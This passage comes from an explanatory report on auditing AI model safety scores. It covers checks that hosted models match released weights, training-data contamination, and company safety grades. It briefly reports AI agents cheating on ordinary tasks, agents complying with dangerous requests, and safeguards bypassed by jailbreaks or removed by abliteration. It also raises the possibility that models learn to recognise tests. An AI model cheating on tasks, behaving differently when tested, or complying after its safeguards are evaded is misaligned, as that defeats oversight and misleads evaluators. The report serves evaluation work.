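If the models are identical, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If A is 0.30, B is 0.34 and C is 0.27, the result is 0.10. To see whether chance could explain that, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 0.10 or higher, the models probably differ.

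With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of changes to the served model. The researchers then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from 11 of the services did not match those from the weights Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, we would expect only one or two of 31 honest services to fail.

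A safety score from Meta's original weights might not apply to those 11 services, even though customers saw the same model name. But a failure doesn't prove that the model has become less safe, or that the host was dishonest, since the host might have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

*DiFR* describes another method, in which an auditor collects one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference copy. The auditor then uses the reference model's word probabilities to rank the service's reply among the others. If the models match, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The audit is harder to recognise because the service receives each question only once.

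A provider can still evade detection by substituting another model for only some requests. If Corvid sent one request in ten to a cheaper model, the discrepancy would shrink to a tenth and the squared value to a hundredth. Plumb would need roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods using only a model's outputs are often weak against realistic forms of substitution. It also notes that auditors of commercial services usually can't control how the service samples its replies or see its internal logs. Its proposed method uses only the reasoning summaries that such services show to users.

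Closed models are harder to check because the auditor has no trusted copy to compare against. Plumb could save Heron's replies to a set of ordinary prompts on the day of the test and compare them with fresh replies later. This could reveal a change since the test, but not whether Corvid supplied the right model in the first place, which would take something like a signed attestation. Some of the prompts should be close to the line between harmless and harmful, because Heron might answer questions about history exactly as before while refusing far fewer requests for malware.

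### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

An evaluator can test an open model without using the developer's servers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has done this with several Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check that compression or a wrong setting had not weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test.

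Z.ai had some influence on the results, although CAISI's report mentions no contact with the company and includes no reply from it. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including a special prompt for mathematics, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also printed Z.ai's published claims beside its own comments.

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the outer safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions, so the developers presumably supplied them. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's help, but it needed help to compare it with closed models.

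An earlier CAISI evaluation, which NIST announced in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

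*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, is the latest Kimi evaluation. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The assessment mentions no contribution or reply from Moonshot.

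Moonshot did not plan to release Kimi K3's weights until 27 July, so the institutes had to test a hosted copy. They ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not name the host. Readers therefore can't tell from the assessment whether the hosted copy was exactly the model Moonshot planned to release. Rerunning the tests on the published weights would settle this.

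The Kimi assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. The institutes may have changed settings or software between tests, but neither document explains the difference. Because the weights and the test are public, an outsider with enough computing power could look for the cause. An outsider couldn't do this for scores on CAISI's questions about malicious hacking and biology, which it keeps private.

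CAISI is independent of these developers, but it isn't neutral. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, lists among the center's duties assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Open weights offer some protection against bias, because DeepSeek could hire any laboratory to repeat the public tests and publish the results without CAISI's help.

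The most recent model evaluation on NIST's news page, published by CAISI on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques had bypassed the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks had failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 figures because the model's weights are public. The Claude figures would be harder to check because Anthropic can change Claude's filters at any time.

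### Open and closed models in one ranking

Artificial Analysis ranked open and closed models together when it launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints, the addresses that customers' software sends requests to, so any filters running there can affect the result. It runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. The company says this simulates how a "motivated actor" could use each model.

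This difference could produce a large score gap between two equally well-trained models. Suppose Heron and an open model called Wren would each refuse 85% of harmful requests on their own. Corvid's filters stop 80% of the harmful requests that Heron would have answered, which raises Heron's refusal rate to 97%. Wren stays at 85%, so the 12-point gap is due entirely to Corvid's filters.

That gap reflects a real difference in the risk of misuse, because a criminal who uses Heron has to get past Corvid's filter, while one who downloads Wren won't install a filter. The comparison may even understate Wren's risk, because someone with the weights can edit them to remove the refusals, a technique known as abliteration. CAISI did not test models altered this way, so it describes its results on open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

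The same gap could mislead a bank choosing a model for its website, because the bank could put a classifier in front of Wren and might get a product as safe as Heron. Filters can also block harmless requests, which would lower a closed model's score on that half of the index.

| Closed model | Open model | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's filters on | No filters | How easily a casual misuser could get harmful help from each |
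| Filters off | No filters | Which model its developer trained to refuse better |
| Developer's filters on | Customer's filters on | Which makes the safer product |
| Developer's filters on | Refusals removed | What a misuser with some technical skill gains from open weights |

The Safety Index makes the comparison in the first row. An outside evaluator usually needs the developer's help to make the comparison in the second row, because only the developer can switch off a closed model's filters. Artificial Analysis also checks whether each refusal came from the model or from the developer's service, which helps with that comparison but can't show how the model would have answered a request that the filters blocked.

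Ubicloud, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the result because it hosts open models, tried to avoid this problem. It left out any prompt that a provider blocked before the model saw it, and found that open models matched the leading closed ones on standard tests. But leaving out blocked prompts can introduce a different bias. Suppose an open model and a closed model would each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, but a filter blocks the 60 most obvious ones before they reach the closed model. The closed model refuses 30 of the remaining 40 and scores 75%, while the open model scores 90%. A fairer method would test both models on only the 40 requests that got past the filter.

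Other trackers published around the same time show mixed results. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that open models had fared worst as autonomous agents. The tracker was probably the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and its test items are private. In Gray Swan's November contest to break models' safeguards, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open models, was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%.

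Closed models also differ a great deal from one another. In Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI compared four closed models. Two withstood its attacks, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Secret weights are therefore weak evidence about how good a developer's safeguards are.

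Arena's first safety ranking for agents, released on 3 December, covers only open models, so it can't show whether they do worse than closed ones. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one to 15 models five times, in a sandbox with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Arena plans to test closed models in the same way and will have to decide whether to leave their filters on.

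### What a score should name

Readers can use a score properly only if they know what it describes. An entry for Heron might contain the following details.

| Detail | What Plumb should state |
|---|---|
| Version | The dated snapshot; for an open model, a hash of the weights and the precision at which Plumb ran them |
| Date | The first and last days of testing |
| Filters | Which ones were on, who ran them, and how many refusals came from them |
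| Server | Corvid, another host, or Plumb itself |
| Attempts | How many times Plumb made each request |
| Expiry | A date, and the changes that would end the score sooner |

In Arena's test, the share of dangerous requests that a model carried out rose from 15% with one attempt to 28.8% with five. The figure would have been 56% if every attempt had carried the same independent 15% risk, so the model must have been more likely to carry out some requests than others. Someone running an open model can retry as often as they like, whereas Corvid could suspend a customer who kept asking Heron for malware.

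A closed model's score should expire when the developer changes the weights, filters or standing instructions. Since Corvid might not announce a change, Plumb could run an equality test every month, comparing Heron's new replies with the ones it saved. If nothing changed all year, the usual 5% threshold would still give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 0.5% would cut that to about 6%, but Plumb would need more replies to detect the same change. When the test raises an alarm, Plumb should mark the score as out of date until it retests Heron.

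A fixed expiry date is also useful, because attackers find new methods even when the model stays the same. Gray Swan puts a measurement date on each chart and keeps a public list of changes, so readers can tell how old a result is. For an open model, Plumb's result for a particular file stays valid as long as people use that file with the same settings. Any claim about how hard the model is to misuse needs an earlier expiry date, because anyone could publish a copy with the refusals removed the day after the test.

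## How control of the training data affects a score

Even if a model's weights never change, its score can be misleading if the test was in its training data. Heron might refuse a request for help with a cyberattack because it has learned to recognise such requests, or because that exact request was among its training examples. Plumb would see the same reply in both cases. Corvid can search its training data for the request, but Plumb can only look for indirect signs in Heron's behaviour.

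Contamination can make a developer look worse as well as better. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous skills will look more dangerous than it is.

### How much a leak adds

Suppose a model would get 70% of a test's items right with no leak. A fifth of the items then leak into its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score rises to

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%.

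An evaluator without the training data could write a fresh set of equally hard items and look for a 5-point gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator would need this many items in each set:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

Few safety tests are that large. Plumb's hidden set of harmful requests has 240 items, and with that many in each set, the chance of detection is less than one in four.

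Someone who can search the training data needs far fewer test items to detect the effect of leaks, because they know which items leaked and can compare the model's score on those with its score on the rest. If the model scored 95% on the leaked items and 70% on the others, a test of about 150 items would usually reveal the difference.

The 95% is an assumption, and real leaks vary widely in their effect. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four plausible answers and no way to work out the right one. Two copies of each model were trained on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one copy had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, even though the training data repeated each record 32 times. Gemma 4 gained over three times as much as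 Mistral on database queries, but less than Mistral on Python tasks.

A test that leaks into a model's training data doesn't always raise the model's score. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models' training data, reported in *Olmo 3* (2025) that GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked completely into its data without improving the score. An evaluator who finds a leak therefore can't tell from that alone how many points to subtract.

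### Close variants and descriptions of tests

A model can also learn from training examples that pose a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these examples semantic duplicates if learning to solve them is enough to solve the test problem. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's initial training data and all of its post-training data, which is used to shape the model's behaviour after initial training. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP and 76% of the problems in CodeForces, both programming tests.

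They then measured the effect on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. They trained models on variants of half the items, at a rate based on what they had found in Ai2's data, and tested them on both halves. Compared with a model trained on clean data, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on the half with variants and 11.4 points higher on the half without. Part of the 11.4-point gain arose because the clean model got worse during training, but two Qwen models also gained 10 to 11 points on the half without variants.

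This weakens the check that caught Corvid, because training on good imitations might have raised Heron's score on the hidden requests too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control, a separate test of the same kind of skill. In their experiments, training on variants of MBPP also raised scores on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, while scores on the control for MuSR stayed flat. The MuSR result is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that control.

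Corvid could fairly reply that training on varied harmful requests is how a developer teaches a model to refuse them. If Heron refuses such requests however people word them, the higher score is deserved. The score is misleading only if the improvement is limited to requests that resemble Plumb's.

Published descriptions of safety tests may also affect scores, because later models may train on the papers, system cards and blog posts that explain how evaluators try to tempt models into misbehaving. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers indirect evidence of this. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of writing about AI, and found that stories of AI behaving well or badly changed how the models answered alignment tests. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The experiment did not measure the effect of test descriptions separately. Training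 on them might improve a model's behaviour everywhere or only help it recognise when it is being tested.

### Searching the training data

A developer usually looks for leaks by searching for text that the test and the training data share. OpenAI's filters matched strings of 50 characters for GPT-4 and runs of 13 words for GPT-3. These searches catch copies but miss most variants. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

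To find the variants, the researchers used a program that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning, then had an AI judge compare the closest matches. The judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other. The result also depends on the researchers' definition of a duplicate, which is broad enough to include training examples that pose a more general problem than the test item.

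A dishonest developer could defeat a simple search of the training data for matching text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes training sets that shared no long run of words with a chosen passage but still taught a model to reproduce it word for word.

### Looking for leaks from outside

Evaluators who lack access to the training data can check for contamination in several ways, and the order test has the simplest statistics. A public benchmark usually lists its items in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than others. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the published order with random shuffles. Without contamination, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more probable than all of 999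 shuffles. But the method needs the model's word probabilities, which many developers withhold, and it fails if the developer shuffled the items or trained on variants. Its accuracy on current models is unclear.

A completion test gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it can supply the rest. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark built from real repairs to public software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which also contained many faulty items.

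Completing a long, specific text is strong evidence that a model trained on it, but this test can raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues found passages that a model could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. It still completed about 40% of them. Many had near-copies elsewhere in the data, which an evaluator would count as contamination anyway, while others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. A failed completion is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

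Evaluators can also ask a model to complete a canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. This shows that documents containing the string got into the training data, but some of those documents are blog posts that only discuss evaluation. A Google employee replied to the post that the company filters out text containing test questions, with or without a canary. Gemini's ability to reproduce the string therefore doesn't show that Google trained on the questions. A model's failure to reproduce the string wouldn't show that the questions were excluded either, because a developer could delete the string and keep the questions.

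Membership tests look for subtler signs that a model has seen a text, such as unusual confidence in its wording. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Each method failed in its own way:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar ones that the model has never seen. It wrongly reported that OLMo 2 had trained on two tests, perhaps because the two groups of items differed in difficulty or style.
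- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference writes artificial items for the comparison. With 2,000 documents, about the size of an ordinary test, it was right in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 23 when it had far more text to learn from.
- CoDeC measures whether showing a model other items from the same test makes it more confident. It gave nearly the same score to the parts of a dataset a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't.

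A newer method, described in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026), does better on open models. It asks a model to predict a word in a test item twice, once with related items before it and once without. The extra items usually help with unfamiliar text but can disrupt recall of a memorised passage. The method needs at most 3,200 requests and no word probabilities. Across 11 open models, it scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. It largely failed on commercial models. Two Claude models produced the expected word at only about 1% of positions, mostly because they replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and results for Kimi and DeepSeek models showed no clear separation.

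Even the 95% may be too high, because the unseen texts were newer than the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of books published before 2020 and after 2023 to explain the problem. A program could tell the two groups apart by their vocabulary and topics, even if the model under test revealed nothing about its training.

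Later training can also hide evidence that a model was trained on test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can conceal the signals that most detection methods use. Lau and colleagues found that other kinds of later training left the signal they used largely intact, though they tested smaller and older models.

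Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To know how often a test gives false alarms, an evaluator would need a copy of the model trained without the suspect items, which nobody outside the company can make. They suggest preparing canaries in advance instead. Plumb could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one with its test and keep the others secret. If Heron later assigned the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, Plumb would know the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000.

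A model can't have memorised newly written test items. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety filters did much worse on new prompts. Contamination may explain this, but the new prompts may also have been harder. OpenAI warns that a model with internet access may find the answers online during the test. Evaluators have to guard against this separately, because searching the training data wouldn't reveal it.

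An evaluator who finds no contamination should report how they checked for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the evaluator's method and access, rather than presenting it as evidence that the training data is clean.

### What fully open data allow

Anyone can download the weights, training data and code of Ai2's OLMo models. Ai2's tracing tool, OLMoTrace, finds passages of a model's reply that appear word for word in the training data, usually within seconds, even though the data run to trillions of tokens. If an OLMo model's refusal of a test request seemed copied, a reader could open any training documents that contained the same words. But the tool misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the reply.

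Open data also let outsiders correct the developer. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test on which Ai2 reported results, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Ai2 has since fixed the error. Researchers can use open data for experiments too. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 memorised passages from OLMo 2's data to see whether the model could still complete them after further training.

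This openness puts Ai2 at a disadvantage, because outsiders can see its mistakes but not those of its rivals. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to assume that Olmo's data are unusually contaminated, since that would punish transparency. A scorecard that deducted points for every confirmed leak would also discourage developers from being open.

### Proof of training data

A developer could in principle prove what it trained on without publishing it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways to convince a verifier that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and commits in advance to the random choices that determine the order of the data. The verifier then picks stretches of training at random, repeats them and checks that each leads from one checkpoint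 to the next. Another check, which takes less computation, uses a model's tendency to do briefly better on data it has just seen.

Repeating the training is expensive. Suppose Heron cost $50 million to train and Corvid saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Repeating 50 of the stretches between checkpoints would cost about $2.5 million. If Corvid had slipped Plumb's requests into one stretch, the verifier would have a 5% chance of picking it. The cheaper check confirms that the declared data went in, but it can't rule out a small addition.

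The verifier must also be able to read the data and the checkpoints, so this role suits a government institute better than Plumb. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the list of data was complete, so someone would still have to search the data for variants of the test.

### What developers disclose

Most developers of closed models describe their training data in a few sentences of the system card, typically as a mixture of public web pages, licensed material and user data. Some also describe the filters they use to remove test items. Spiesberger and colleagues were able to recreate the filters from these descriptions, but outsiders can't see what the filters missed in a developer's own data.

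The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, the general types of licensed and user data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains. They must also describe any data that other AI models generated for training. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a similar high-level summary.

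Neither is detailed enough to show whether a test's answers were in the training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public software projects. If a developer's summary listed GitHub, which hosts them, a reader would learn that the fixes could be in the training data, but not whether the developer had collected those projects or filtered the fixes out. The EU summary is meant largely to help copyright holders, who may only need to know that a company copied from their site, while an evaluator needs to know whether individual test items were included.

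Developers could fill this gap without revealing much else. For each test in a system card, they could state how they searched the training data for test items, how many items matched, and what the model scored with and without those items.

### Reasons for secrecy and partial access

Copyright gives developers a strong motive for secrecy. Zhang and colleagues note that proof of training on particular works plays a key role in recent lawsuits against AI companies, and a complete list of Heron's training data could provide that proof. The public has less reason to sympathise with this motive than with the others, since the secrecy may protect a company from legitimate claims. Copyright also doesn't justify refusing to search for test items, because a developer can report how many of Plumb's requests are in the data without disclosing anything about novels or newspapers.

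Developers also compete through their choice of data, and a rival could copy a published mixture without running the experiments used to choose it. Privacy is a more serious concern. Cebere and colleagues point out that web data contain personal information, and that medical models have memorised rare patients' profiles even after identifying details were removed. Publishing all of a model's training data would make this information easier to find.

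None of these reasons rules out private access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what auditors may not read. Corvid could also put a searchable copy of its data in an enclave that would release only the number of matches with Plumb's hidden requests.

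For a safety test, evaluators could begin with the post-training data, which is much smaller than the rest and is where a developer normally teaches a model what to refuse. A random sample of the larger initial data would also be useful, but only for finding common problems. Spiesberger and colleagues found many variants of test items in a 1% sample because the variants were common throughout the data, but a sample that size would have had only a 1% chance of including a single leaked file.

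Plumb would still need assurance that Corvid had put all the training data into the searchable copy. An auditor could compare the copy's size with the amount of text recorded in the training logs, which would expose a large omission. But Plumb's 300 harmful requests might come to 15,000 tokens out of several trillion, too few for their absence to show in that comparison.

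## Company grades built from public documents and surveys

An evaluator needs a company's cooperation to search its training data, but anyone can grade its published policies. Graders can therefore cover companies that would never give an evaluator access, and ask about things that testing a model would not reveal, such as whether employees can safely report a problem. But they have to decide how much to trust what a company publishes, and what to conclude when it publishes nothing.

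### How the Future of Life Institute calculates its grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available by 3 June. The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports, public test results and survey answers into grading sheets. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

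| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
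| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within a domain. This lets them ignore an empty policy document. But readers can't recalculate a grade, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. The domains count equally, although some have far more indicators than others. If a reviewer weighted every indicator in a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would be worth 1/24 of the overall grade, and each of the ten on information sharing would be worth 1/60.

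Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 that a C+ requires, though the results section of the same report still gives it a C+. If four reviewers had graded a domain, one of them raising OpenAI's grade there from a C+ to a B would have restored its overall C+.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, which has 35 questions according to the method section and 34 according to the appendix. Answering counts as an information-sharing indicator, and going from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score under equal weights. That is more than twice what OpenAI lost and far more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume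 official reports are truthful".

### One indicator, from survey to grade

For the indicator on outside testing before release, the survey asks companies who tested their most capable public model, what access the testers had, and for how long. It also asks whether the tests were finished before the company's own staff began using the model widely. OpenAI answered that its outside tests were finished after wide internal use began.

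The institute's staff copied this answer into the grading sheet, along with details from OpenAI's system card. Reviewers read this material together with the evidence on five other indicators, including OpenAI's own tests and its rewards for people who report faults. Each reviewer in the risk assessment domain then gave OpenAI one letter grade. These grades averaged a C+, which counted for a sixth of OpenAI's overall grade.

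If OpenAI had falsely answered "before", that answer would have appeared on the sheet, and the reviewers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Inventing an evaluator would be riskier, because a journalist could check with the evaluator. But only the company's staff, and perhaps the evaluators, know when internal use began, how many requests evaluators could send, or whether the company kept a record of them. The institute could ask evaluators to confirm such answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named Apollo Research, for example, although confidentiality agreements might prevent it from replying.

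The published report contains at least one wrong survey answer, probably by accident. When asked whether it had released the same version of its model that it tested, OpenAI appears to reply that it made small changes to "3.1 Pro", a Google model. The text is identical to Google DeepMind's answer. The grading sheet records that OpenAI released the version it tested, so the reviewers probably saw the right answer. The report also describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, but Meta had answered that its tests came before internal use. Readers can find these mistakes only because the institute publishes its grading sheets and the survey answers.

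A company that skips some questions still counts as having answered the survey. Anthropic named an outside tester but left several of the follow-up questions blank, including the one on timing. The grading sheet lists these points as "not specified", and Anthropic received the same C+ for risk assessment as OpenAI.

Gaps in the evidence can also make a company seem to have had less outside review than it did. The sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies on whether outside experts had reviewed the company's own safety evaluations. METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's risk arguments that spring, but they concerned Claude Opus 4.6, and the sheet covers its successor, Opus 4.7. A reader could easily conclude that no outsider had ever examined Anthropic's reasoning.

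### SaferAI and the other ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, uses narrower evidence and stricter scoring rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the policies in which twelve companies describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept.

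Each criterion receives a score from 0% to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 51%.

| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
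|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers | Safety frameworks only |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers |
| Weights | Each reviewer's choice within a domain; domains count equally | Published weights for criteria; four dimensions count equally |
| Practice not mentioned | No fixed rule | 0% |
| What readers can check | The evidence and survey answers, but not individual grades | A score, with quotations and reasons, for each of 780 judgements |

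A company that disagrees with its SaferAI score can point to the exact passage it thinks the researchers misread, or recalculate the total with different weights. The scores still involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and readers can look up the reasoning behind G42's scores.

The greater weakness is that a company may not follow its framework. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document similar to a system card. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used a wider range of public documents, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI later narrowed the evidence, partly because large companies publish more, which could have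 given them an advantage.

The choice of evidence can change how companies rank. In SaferAI's study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Meta gained in SaferAI's study by describing possible disasters and its monitoring plans in more detail, while AI Lab Watch also considered practices outside the frameworks, such as safety research. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so a company could in principle score well by thoroughly describing poor safety practices.

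These scorecards share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. If SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a framework, the omission could affect both SaferAI's score and the institute's.

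Readers also cannot compare the scores directly. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the institute's reviewers and 34% from SaferAI. The difference may come partly from timing, since SaferAI assessed an earlier version, but SaferAI also deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets.

### When a company says nothing

Suppose a domain has ten indicators. Corvid discloses enough for a reviewer to grade six of them, and its average on those six is 3.0, a B. If silence counts as zero, its grade is

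(6 × 3.0 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 1.8.

If silence counts as unknown, each of the other four could deserve anything from an F to an A, worth 4.0. The highest possible grade is then

(6 × 3.0 + 4 × 4.0) / 10 = 3.4.

The reviewer can say only that Corvid deserves a score between 1.8 and 3.4, or between a C- and a B+. If a rival discloses all ten items and averages 2.5, it beats Corvid when undisclosed items count as zero. Otherwise, nobody can tell which company is better.

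A reviewer could avoid the problem by averaging only the six known indicators, but this would reward Corvid for hiding its worst practices. If the four missing practices each deserve a D, worth 1.0, full disclosure would give Corvid an average of 2.2. Corvid would lose 0.8 points by disclosing them if the reviewer had been ignoring the gaps, but gain 0.4 if the reviewer had been counting them as zero.

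Counting silence as zero therefore encourages disclosure better, but a company whose practice deserves an F gets the same mark whether it admits this or says nothing. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, and received an F for risk assessment. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not answered the survey, also received an F. Z.ai may well have deserved the grade, but its disclosure did not improve its mark in that domain.

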